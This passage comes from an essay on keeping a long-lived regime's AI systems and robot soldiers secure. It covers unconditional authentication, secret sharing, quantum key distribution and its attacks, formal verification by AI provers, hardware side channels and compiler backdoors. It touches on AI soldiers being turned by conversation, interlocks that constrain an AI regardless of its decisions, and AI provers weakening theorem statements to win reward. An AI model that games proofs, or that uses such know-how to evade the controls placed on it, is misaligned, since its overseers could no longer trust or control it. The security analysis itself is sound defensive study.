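Using a number on the list twice would be much worse. If the sender had used 50 for the orders to depots 4 and 5, their tags would be 27 and 76. Subtracting them gives r² = 49, so r must be 7 or 94. Numbering the messages prevents this mistake. It also stops an enemy from resending old orders, because the receiver can discard any message whose number isn't higher than the last one accepted. The receiver can also tell from the numbers when a message has gone missing, but Bernstein notes that nothing helps if the network loses every message.

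Engineers usually replace the long list with numbers that AES generates from a 32-byte key. Both sides then have to store only the key, but security again depends on AES being hard to break. Engineers do this for convenience, and a regime that cared enough about permanence could afford the disks to store the full list.

The same method could protect the regime's stored copy of its original AI. Instead of authenticating the copy again whenever a signature scheme became outdated, as Section 1 described, the regime could choose a million independent keys at the start, calculate a tag for the file under each one, and open one key a year to check the file. The keys and tags would take up 48 megabytes. For a one-terabyte file, a substitute would have about a 2^-92 chance of passing any given check. A thief who stole next year's key could make a substitute that passed only that year's check, because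 each check would use a different key.

An army needs more key than a single garrison, because each of the ten million robot soldiers needs a separate list, just as each needed a separate key in section 4. At one command a day for a million years, each soldier would have to store about 6 gigabytes and the high command 58 petabytes, which would fit in a large data centre. An order to the whole army would need ten million tags, totalling only 160 megabytes.

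### Splitting a secret among several holders

Somebody has to keep the high command's keys, which raises the conflict from section 1, that spare copies guard against loss but also give thieves more to steal. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) presents a way to ease this conflict. It begins with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

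Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. We again keep remainders, this time after division by 11. The dealer draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step. The heights after one, two and three steps are 10, 2 and 5, and each holder gets one of them. The first two holders subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which is 3 after taking the remainder, and then subtract 3 from 10 to recover 7. The second holder alone knows only that the line passes through 2 at the second step. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so this holder has learned nothing about the secret.

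To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve with an x² term, and each further holder required adds the next power of x. If any six of eleven sites can recover a key, the key survives the destruction of any five sites, and a thief who robs five others still knows nothing about it. The threshold also determines how many sites can block an action. If recovery takes eight of the eleven sites, any four can prevent it.

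Shamir suggested storing shares of a company's signing key on cards held by its executives. A machine would combine any three shares to rebuild the key, sign a cheque and then destroy the key. Someone who had tampered with the machine could keep a copy of the key. Wegman–Carter tags allow a safer arrangement, because a tag is a sum of secret numbers multiplied by public ones. If the holders have shares of r, r² and the next number on the list, each can calculate the same sum from their own shares and publish the result. Combining the results gives the tag without anyone rebuilding the key.

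Over a long period, a thief might rob enough sites one at a time. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, proposed renewing the shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. In the toy example, the holders add the heights of a new random line that starts at 0 to their shares. If the line rises by 6 at each step, the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 5, 3 and 1, which still lead back to 7. But a thief with the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would calculate 6, because the two points are on different lines. In practice every holder contributes a random line, so no single holder knows the total change. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, note that such schemes keep a secret even if an attacker eventually corrupts every holder, as long as not too many are corrupt in the same period.

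Renewing the shares can make theft of the secret far less likely. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance each month of robbing any given site, independently of the others. With fixed shares, the thief has an even chance of holding six of the eleven within six years. If the sites renew their shares every month and throw the thief out each time, the chance of losing six in a given month is about 4 in 10 billion, which adds up to roughly half a percent over a million years.

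That calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, and no theorem about secret sharing can rule out a single cause making several fail together. The holders must also really delete their old shares. The renewal messages need one-time pads of their own, since anyone who recorded and decrypted them could update a stolen share. For a 256-bit secret renewed daily, each of eleven sites would use about 120 gigabytes of pad in a million years to send these messages. The holders also have to agree on which shares are current, even when some holders are faulty or lying, which section 7 discusses.

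### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people make new shared keys by sending light, so they don't need a courier to bring the next disk. In its best-known form, the sender encodes each random bit in a single particle of light, a photon, choosing at random between two encodings. The receiver measures each photon in one of the two encodings, also chosen at random. Measuring a photon in the wrong encoding gives a random answer and destroys the original bit. Afterwards the two announce which encodings they used, without revealing the bits, and keep the bits for which they made the same choice.

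An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement has to guess the encodings too. Half the guesses will be wrong, and a wrong guess will give the receiver the wrong bit half the time, so about a quarter of the kept bits will disagree. If the sender and receiver compare 100 of them, the chance of finding no disagreement is about 3 in 10 trillion. Real lines produce some errors even without an eavesdropper, so the users shorten the remaining key enough to remove whatever an eavesdropper might have learned.

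QKD users also need to know whom they are talking to. *QKD Entity Source Authentication* (2023) explains that an attacker who can forge the open messages can agree one key with each user and relay everything between them. The users can prevent this with Wegman–Carter tags, but only if they already share a secret. *EAQKD* (2026) describes a system that begins with such a key and sets aside part of each new one to authenticate the next session. Portmann's proof shows that the errors from small imperfections in these recycled keys only add up. Earlier researchers had feared that the total error might grow exponentially. QKD therefore turns a short shared key into a long one, which no method that sends only ordinary data can do without a hardness assumption.

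The proof covers photons in the fibre, but attackers have targeted the machines at each end. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, took control of the detectors in two commercial systems and showed that an eavesdropper could get the whole key without leaving a trace. Bright light stops such a detector from responding to single photons. The attacker can then send pulses that register only when the receiver chooses the same encoding as the attacker, so the errors that would reveal the eavesdropping never appear. Designers can add a second detector for bright light, but other attacks followed. *Robustness of fiber-optic attenuators to 1061-nm sub-nanosecond pulsed laser radiation* (2026) found that laser pulses could weaken some of the parts that dim the sender's light, and that a saboteur could do this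 before installation.

A spy might not need to touch the fibre. Fujiwara, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Vulnerability in QKD Equipment*, picked up radio waves three metres from a prototype transmitter and found that the waves varied with which of four quantum states it was preparing. In a preliminary test, a simple classifier identified three of the states about 75 percent of the time and the fourth 52 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test was easier than real spying because the transmitter kept repeating one state. Closing the door of a shielded rack cut the leak by a factor of about 130 on average. Listening to radio waves doesn't disturb the photons, so the users' error check would not detect it.

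Device-independent QKD tries to remove the need to trust the equipment. The two sides measure entangled particles and check whether their results are correlated more strongly than results fixed in advance could be. If the correlation is strong enough, nobody else can know the results, whoever built the machines. In *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues did this with two atoms joined by 11 kilometres of fibre, wound on spools in a single laboratory. They also showed that the method could in principle produce key over 100 kilometres, given enough data.

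The 11-kilometre experiment ran for 624 hours and produced enough data for about 17 kilobytes of key, which would authenticate roughly a thousand commands. It allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance that the key was not secure. Over about 7,000 years of such runs, these chances would add up to 100%, and the guarantee would no longer mean anything. Users could reduce the chance for each run by accepting a shorter key. The method also assumes that no information leaks from the laboratories, so a radio receiver outside could defeat it by picking up signals from the equipment.

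Government agencies are unenthusiastic about QKD. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* objects that it needs special equipment, that long networks often depend on relay stations whose staff could steal keys, and that an enemy can cut off the supply of keys just by disturbing the light. In August 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ruled out supporting QKD for government or military use. Its *Quantum networking technologies* favors post-quantum cryptography, which also provides authentication.

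These agencies are advising organisations that are willing to rely on lattice problems staying hard for some decades. A regime planning for a million years would have more reason to want QKD, but less use for it than one might expect, because couriers could deliver its keys instead. A garrison that receives one command a second needs about 500 megabytes of key a year, which a courier can carry in a pocket.

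### What a regime would still have to trust

NCSC accepts that keys shared in advance can work "in some controlled environments" but says they are hard to manage on a large scale. A regime that manufactures its own soldiers controls the environment about as well as anyone could. It could keep its orders genuine and secret, and keep its original AI unaltered, without relying on any hard problem. The chance of a lucky forgery would be negligible compared with the yearly risk of 7 in 10 million from section 1. The possibility that we live in Pessiland, which threatened the hash-based signatures in section 4, would not affect these protections.

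The regime still has to deliver the first keys by hand, and later ones too unless it trusts its QKD machines. Sending a new pad encrypted with an old one uses up as much pad as it delivers. The keys must also be truly random. If a factory filled the disks by running a program on a short starting number, the regime would be relying on that program's security without knowing it.

Theft is a greater danger, because copying a disk leaves no mark on it. A thief who copied a garrison's full million-year supply of key could forge its orders for the rest of that time. Delivering one year's key at a time limits the damage from a theft to a year, but it requires a million deliveries, and each gives a courier a chance to copy the key. The schedule for replacing signing keys in section 1 involves the same trade-off.

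These methods also can't replace ordinary public-key signatures. A garrison that can check a tag can also make one, so it could forge an order and claim the high command sent it. An outside judge could not tell who was lying. Theorists have designed unconditional signatures for fixed groups whose members all receive secret checking keys beforehand, but no one else can check them. A regime that wanted citizens or foreign-made machines to verify its announcements would have to use hash-based signatures, which rely on an unproved assumption.

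None of these methods protects the computers at each end. A flaw in the garrison's software could let an intruder skip the tag check, and section 6 discusses how far proof can rule out such flaws. *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, supports the view quoted in section 2 that attackers seldom get in by breaking the cryptography.

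Secret sharing raises the number of people who must conspire, but it doesn't stop the successors described in section 1, who would lawfully inherit all the shares. If six of the eleven holders came to have different goals from the founders, every soldier would still accept their orders as genuine.

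## How far can proof rule out holes in software and hardware?

The tags described in section 5 protect a garrison only if its computer checks each one before obeying the order. Many break-ins exploit mistakes in ordinary programs like the one that does this checking. Testing can find such mistakes, but it can't show that none are left. Formal verification can, within limits, by giving a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input.

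### Proving a toy program correct

Suppose each order reaches the garrison's computer with a number n in front, from 0 to 255, which gives its length in bytes. The program has 100 bytes of memory set aside for orders. If n + 4 is no more than 100, it copies the order into this space and adds four bytes to record the time of arrival. Otherwise it throws the order away. An engineer would verify the program in four steps:

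1. Write a specification. Here it is that the program never writes outside its 100 bytes, whatever arrives.
2. Write a model of the machine, which states exactly what each instruction does. This computer stores numbers in eight bits, so a sum that goes past 255 starts again from 0.
3. Look for a proof that the program always meets the specification on that machine. Here the attempt fails. If n is 253, n + 4 should be 257, but the machine stores 1. That is less than 100, so the program copies 253 bytes into a space for 100. The engineer changes the test to "n is no more than 96", which involves no addition, and the proof now works.
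4. Run a checker, a small program that compares every line of the proof with a short list of logical rules.

Only the four lengths from 252 to 255 trigger the flaw, and testers would soon hit one of them. On a machine with 64-bit numbers, four of the 2^64 possible lengths would trigger it, and a tester who tried a billion random lengths a second would need about 146 years, on average, to find one. The SHA-3 hash function's designers made this same mistake in code that contained it from 2011 until the cryptographer Nicky Mouha found it in 2022. By then, Python and PHP had copied the code.

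The checker rejects any false step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was a careless student or a hostile AI. People still have to trust the specification, the model of the machine and the checker itself.

### What people proved by hand

A microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls what memory and devices every other program can use. If it works properly, an intruder who takes over one program can't reach the others. In 2009 a team in Sydney proved that seL4, a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says the proof covers 7,500 of those lines and is 200,000 lines long. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the effort at 20 person-years, and the team thought it could do the job again in eight.

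The team had to trust the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *seL4*). Their later proof about the kernel's machine code removed the need to trust the compiler (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, showed that on 64-bit Arm processors the kernel also stops programs from getting any information they aren't authorised to have. Nobody has yet verified a version in which one kernel runs on several processor cores at once.

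CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, and it comes with a proof that the translation keeps each program's meaning. The proof took six person-years, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) counts eight lines of proof for every line of the compiler. Independent tests suggest that the effort was worthwhile. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325 bugs found by feeding random programs to C compilers. They used about six years of processor time to test CompCert and found bugs in its unproved parts, but none in the proved core.

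Verified cryptography is already in wide use. Firefox has used parts of HACL*, a library with proofs of correctness, since 2017. Python's developers replaced their SHA-3 code with code from HACL* in 2023 and finished replacing the rest of Python's built-in hash functions in 2025. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in the language Rust and verifying it with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Microsoft verifies the code as its engineers wrote it, not a version that is easier to prove.

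DARPA, the US military's research agency, put verified software to a more hostile test in a programme called HACMS. Its engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, around seL4 and other verified parts. In 2015, hackers hired to test the system spent six weeks trying to take it over. They had the source code and started with control of one compartment of the helicopter's computer, but never got out of it to interfere with the flight. Six weeks is a short test compared with a million years. Still, most of the helicopter's software had no proof. A small proved kernel separated the hackers' compartment from the rest, so they could do little with any flaws they found there.

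### Rice's theorem and injected code

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, such as opening the gate without an order. Some people think this makes provably secure software impossible. A program could, for example, search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers and open the gate if it finds one. Nobody could tell whether that program was safe without settling the conjecture.

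But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works on every program. An engineer needs a proof for just one program and can write that program to make the proof easier. A regime could refuse to run any software that came without a proof. It would turn away some harmless programs but lose little by doing so.

A proof can also exclude attacks that nobody had in mind when writing the specification. Suppose an online service adds positive numbers, and somebody has proved only that its answers are always positive. If an attacker could make the service run their own code, perhaps by sending so much data that some of it overwrites the program, that code could answer zero. The proof shows that the service never answers zero, so attackers have no way to run their own code on it, even by methods not yet invented. The same reasoning applies to any property that an attacker's code could violate, which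 includes almost every property worth proving.

This argument requires a model detailed enough to represent the attack. If writing to one variable in the model can never overwrite another, the proof can't rule out an overflow in the real machine. The argument also rules out only attacks that give complete control. Suppose the specification for a gate is that it stays shut between midnight and six. A proof rules out injected code, since such code could open the gate at one in the morning, but a flaw could still let anyone open it at noon.

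### What AI has done to the cost

Until recently, proofs like these took too much work for almost everyone. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, needed nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, according to *PROMISE* (2026). Verifying large programs looked hopeless. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from limited data that the effort of verification grows with the square of a program's size. Linux has about 40 million lines, roughly 4,000 times as many as seL4, so if seL4 takes eight person-years, Linux would take 4,000² × 8, or 128 million person-years.

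AI improved quickly at this work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Claude could complete many difficult steps but needed a human to manage the project. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, noted in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but that AI could not yet prove it correct. The same month, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* described how Claude proved one stage of a compiler correct. The researchers gave it advice in English but wrote none of the proof.

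In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced the largest software verification project so far. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into theorems about the compiled code of 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each theorem covers every input under 64 megabytes, or about 2^512,000,000 inputs. Claude proved that for each of these inputs the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

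The work took a few weeks. The proofs came to 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. According to the same report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

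A program can give wrong answers without ever crashing, and even a decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy the theorem. But code injected by an attacker could make a program crash, so the proofs also rule out a takeover through any of the 239 entry points, provided the real machine behaves like the model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proved more ambitious properties of less code. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to verify security guarantees of the messaging app Signal in its compiled code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program linked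 to Signal's library, not the whole library, and leave out key generation. The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography is secure, so the doubts raised in sections 2 to 4 still apply.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to proving small systems correct. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated that using AI to prove seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. The original proof took 20 person-years, which would cost $4 million at $200,000 a year for each expert. The AI estimate is rough because it assumes that each goal would cost as much as an average benchmark problem, and the system it is based on solved only 54 percent of one set of competition problems. A newer tool, described in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), solved up to 100 percent of the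 problems in two of its five benchmarks and cost up to 31 percent less than its strongest rival.

These results don't refute the estimate that effort grows with the square of a program's size, because the programs were small. If the estimate is right, proving 239 programs of equal size separately takes 1/239 of the effort of proving one program as large as all of them together. A regime would therefore benefit from copying the helicopter's design, in which a proved kernel keeps small proved programs apart. It could also take on the large proofs. Ten million AI engineers, each working no faster than a human expert, would finish the 128 million person-years of work for Linux in about 13 years, if they could divide the work evenly.

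### Specifications that leave something out

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks, 12 years after other researchers had proved that its method of agreeing on a key was secure. Their attack, KRACK, blocks the last message a phone sends when it sets up a key with the network. The network gets no reply to its previous message, so it sends that message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. As a result, it encrypts new packets with the same stream of key as old ones. The same mistake let American codebreakers read Soviet messages encrypted with one-time pads (see section 5).

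The proof is still correct. It established that nobody else learns the key, and the attacker never does. But the specification didn't require a phone to install each key only once.

AI could make specification mistakes more common. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to translate the false statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean (the correct value is 45). The AI made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement was true whatever followed "then". The paper also cites a study in which 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements passed Lean's checks for form, but only 60.5 percent meant what they should have. Rewarding an AI for finishing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken statements until they are easy to prove.

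A similar problem arises when the model describes a copy of the program instead of the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents rewrote 16 percent of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, as 613,318 lines of Lean. The project produced 418 bug reports. The agents tested each piece against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. These tests are useful, but they can miss a difference between the copy and the original, just as they can miss a bug. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided this problem by proving theorems about the machine code that the computer runs.

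The best reply to the problem of wrong specifications is that people have much less to read than if they had to check the proofs themselves. The Signal proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 260 hours to read those lines and more than 30 working years to read the proofs. Mistakes in specifications for internal parts do little harm, because a proof about the whole system would fail if the parts didn't fit together. Engineers can also test a specification by putting known bugs back into the program. Google DeepMind's researchers restored two old bugs, and the machine-checked proofs showed that each one violated a security theorem. This kind of test would not have caught KRACK, because nobody had thought of that flaw.

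### The edges of the proof

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols, although protocol bugs are common in similar systems without proofs.

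In a later test with similar results, an AI agent attacked a file compression program written and verified in Lean, running it more than 105 million times with unusual inputs. The agent found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs every Lean program. It also found a way to crash the compression program through a part that nobody had verified.

Engineers can respond by extending proofs to cover more of the system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete program on the kind of processor most servers use, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including the standard library code that runs before the program's own first line. The proof no longer depends on the compiler, which matters because a compiler can also hide deliberate backdoors (section 7). It still assumes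 that the program runs on one particular processor, that Linux grants every request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. A proof about Linux itself could remove the second assumption, and further proofs could do the same for assumptions about the layers below, down to the chip.

In 2019 Andreas Lööw and colleagues extended this approach to the hardware design. They linked proofs about a program, its compiler and the circuit diagram of the simple processor that runs it, with no gaps between them. That leaves only the physical chip, which no mathematical proof can cover.

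### Hardware that departs from its model

A modern processor predicts whether a test will succeed, runs ahead before the result is known, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Suppose a program reads item n from a list of 100 items after checking that n is no more than 100, and somebody has proved that it never reads anything else. In an attack called Spectre, which researchers announced in January 2018, the attacker first sends many valid values of n, so that the processor predicts the test will succeed. The attacker then sends a value above 100.

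The processor briefly reads a secret from beyond the end of the list and uses it to choose another memory cell to fetch. When the guess proves wrong, the processor discards both results, but the fetched cell stays in its fast memory. The attacker times how long various cells take to read and works out the secret from which one is fast. This can't happen in a model where instructions run strictly one after another. Processors had been guessing this way for more than 20 years before anyone published the attack.

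Memory chips can also behave differently from their model. They store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next row. In 2014 researchers found that this effect, called Rowhammer, could change bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. An attacker can use it to alter data that their program has no permission to write. Manufacturers added protections, but in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google bypassed them on the current generation of memory and took full control of an ordinary PC in 109 seconds.

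These attacks work against verified software, but a regime could avoid both by accepting slower processors and more expensive memory. Simple processors don't run ahead on guesses, which Spectre relies on, and they are fast enough to check orders. Static memory stores each bit in a small circuit that keeps restoring it, so it doesn't suffer from Rowhammer in the same way. It is too expensive for a whole data centre, but a regime could afford it for the few computers that hold the root of trust. Researchers have also begun to model processors that do run ahead, so that they can prove software safe against Spectre.

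### Leaks through time and radio waves

A side channel leaks secrets through time, power, heat or another physical effect instead of through the program's output. Suppose the garrison's computer checks the 16 bytes of a tag one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A forger can try all 256 values for the first byte, see which one the computer takes slightly longer to reject, and then do the same for each later byte. This takes at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, attempts, instead of the 2^128 or so that section 5 relied on. The program still meets the specification that it accepts only correct tags.

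Programmers can fix this by always comparing all 16 bytes. They can also put timing into the specification, by requiring that a secret never affects which instructions run or which memory cells the program reads. In practice they often deal with timing afterwards. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with proofs of correctness, but the researchers had to build separate tests to check that its timing didn't depend on secrets.

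Even a proof about timing depends on how the processor behaves. In June 2022, weeks before mathematicians broke SIKE, another team stole SIKE keys over a network from programs that followed all the rules about timing. The attack, called Hertzbleed, worked because the processors adjusted their clock speed according to their power use, which varied with the data. A processor that ran at a fixed speed would have resisted the attack. But its power use would still vary, and it would still give off radio waves, like the quantum transmitter in section 5, so the regime would also need to shield the room.

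An attacker who can touch the machine has more options. Intel and AMD sell secure processors that encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Each processor also uses a secret key to certify to outsiders what software it is running. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how to steal such keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They placed a device between the memory and the rest of the computer and recorded the encrypted data as it went past. The same data at the same address always encrypted to the same result, so they could recognise values while the processor was calculating a signature and work out the secret key from them. They could then certify a machine they controlled as a genuine secure one. A few weeks earlier, largely the same researchers had published a similar attack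 on older memory, and a separate team had published another, using a device that cost about $50.

Intel and AMD replied that their threat models exclude attackers with physical access. That is reasonable for a company renting out computers in a guarded building, but the regime's soldiers carry their computers into battle, where an enemy can capture them. An earlier Intel design would have prevented the October attack by mixing a fresh number into the encryption each time it wrote to memory, but Intel dropped this feature from its server chips to protect larger memories at higher speed. As with the lattices in section 3, a regime that cared more about permanence than performance could choose the slower design. It could also give every soldier a separate key, as in section 4, so that a captured machine would reveal only its own key.

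### Flaws in the checker

A flaw in a proof checker is especially dangerous because anyone who can prove one contradiction can usually prove anything. An insider could write a program with a backdoor and use the flaw to prove that it has none. This is a realistic worry, since Lean's developers published two reports in August 2026 on flaws that made its checker unreliable, and AI agents are good at finding such flaws.

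The developers responded by adding more checkers. Lean now comes with four besides the official one, and users can run their proofs through all five (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of the new checkers, con-leche, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but a fault in Lean's own compiler could still make the checker go wrong. An AI therefore translated con-leche into Rust, which has a separate compiler, and the developers proved that the translation follows the same method. For both versions to accept a false proof, the two unrelated compilers would probably need to have matching faults.

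But all five checkers apply the same logical rules. If those rules contained a contradiction, a false proof could pass every checker, however many there were. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the proof about con-leche has to assume that a form of set theory is consistent. Mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction. This is again evidence from failed attacks, but a contradiction would upset most of modern mathematics, and few people expect one.

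### Does the gap close?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proving a system correct could be "the last patch you need". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about proof but is little reassured by claims that a system is formally verified, because people mean such different things by the term. The evidence favours Galois on errors of logic. Every flaw that Fonseca's team found was outside the proved protocols, and AI can now extend proofs into areas where they used to take too much work.

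A correct proof also doesn't depend on a record of surviving attacks, as trust in a cipher does. Such a record is weak evidence, since 28 years without a break can hardly distinguish an unbreakable cipher from one that would last 500 years (section 2). If the proof is correct and its specification and model are right, the program will be as safe in its millionth year as in its first. The risk of a mistake is then mostly taken once, at the start, which fits the optimists' answer in section 1 that risks in different years need not be independent.

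The physical part of the gap has not been shrinking in the same way, because manufacturers keep changing their chips. In 2014 Rowhammer took at least 139,000 accesses to change a bit. By 2020, after manufacturers had made memory cells smaller, fewer than 10,000 were enough for some chips. A regime could stop this by keeping one old, slow, well-studied design forever, but it would still have to manufacture new chips. If it replaced them every 20 years, a million years would require 50,000 generations. For an even chance that none of them departed fatally from the model, the risk for each generation would have to be about 1.4 in 100,000. Having three factories make chips to different designs, and taking the majority result for every computation, would reduce the risk of accidents but do less against a saboteur with access to all three.

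Human intent is harder to specify, because somebody first has to know what they want. "Never obey an order without a valid tag" is easy to write in mathematics, but "stay loyal to the constitution" isn't, and an AI soldier's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote by hand. An enemy might change that behaviour just by talking to the soldier, without injecting any code. The proof in the online service example wouldn't apply, because there is no specification for the conversation to violate.

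A regime could put a small program, proved correct, between an AI soldier and its weapons, so that they fire only during an authorised battle, whatever the AI decides. It could also prove that nobody has altered the AI's weights since the factory installed them. But once the battle begins, the AI can shoot its own commander without violating the specification.

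## Can insiders, successors and copies be kept from taking over?

An AI soldier can shoot its own commander during an authorised battle without a stolen password or a software flaw, and most human traitors don't need either one. Suppose the officer who signs the high command's orders decides to sign an order for the garrison to open its gates. The signature is valid because the officer uses the real key, so the garrison's computer accepts the order, as its specification requires. A longer key wouldn't prevent this, because the officer doesn't need to break the cipher.

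The signature does show whose key signed the order, which would help convict the officer if the regime's courts were still operating. To prevent the harm, the regime has to ensure that nobody can do anything fatal alone. This is hardest where one person's work ends up inside everything else, and the standard example is a compiler.

### A backdoor with no source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* explains how somebody who once controlled the compiler could leave a backdoor that nobody would find by reading source code.

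Thompson began with a harmless example. People usually write a compiler in the language it translates. In C, "\v" stands for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. The first programmer to add "\v" to the compiler has to write the number 11 in its source. Once the new compiler is running, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the compiler already translates "\v" as 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later version of the compiler inherits it.

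A compiler can inherit a backdoor in the same way. Thompson added code to a compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program accepted an extra password of his choice. He added more code so that when the compiler compiled its own source, the new compiler contained both additions. He then compiled and installed this compiler, and deleted the additions from the source. Anyone who read the source afterwards would find nothing wrong, but recompiling everything would put the backdoor back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

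An engineer who tampered with the compiler in the regime's first year could therefore leave a backdoor into the garrison's computer that still worked 900,000 years later, without help from any accomplice in the meantime.

Thompson offered no remedy, but *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes one that Wheeler worked out in a paper of 2005 and a doctoral thesis of 2009. Suppose the regime suspects its compiler, A, which somebody supposedly made by having A translate its own source. The regime finds an unrelated compiler, T, and does the following:

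1. It uses T to compile A's source. The result, B, has different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should do the same job, because it comes from the same source.
2. It uses B to compile A's source again. Call the result C.
3. It compares C with A. If A is honest, A and B do the same job, so they should turn the same source into identical machine code. If A contains a hidden backdoor and B does not, C will differ from A.

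Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate backdoor. T could even contain a backdoor, as long as translating A's source didn't trigger it. The defender can also choose or write T after the attack, so the engineer would have to guess in the first year which compilers people would use for checking in the year 900,000. This is one of the few cases in which a long time horizon favours the defender. The proofs about machine code in section 6 are another answer, because they don't depend on the compiler.

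When Wheeler announced the thesis on a mailing list, Gadi Evron replied (*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, 2009) that the problem continues up and down the chain of trust "until at some point you take something on blind faith". Wheeler answered that the word "compiler" can be stretched to cover many of the other components. Chips are harder to cover because, unlike files, they can't easily be compared. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor that a single employee at a chip factory could produce by adding as little as one logic gate. Wheeler is hopeful about an X-ray technique that could let designers check a finished chip without destroying it.

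### More than two years of useful work

Wheeler's method shows that a program matches its source code, but the source may be malicious. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to xz, a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, ran the project. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for another maintainer. Jia Tan did good work and by 2023 was publishing new versions of the program.

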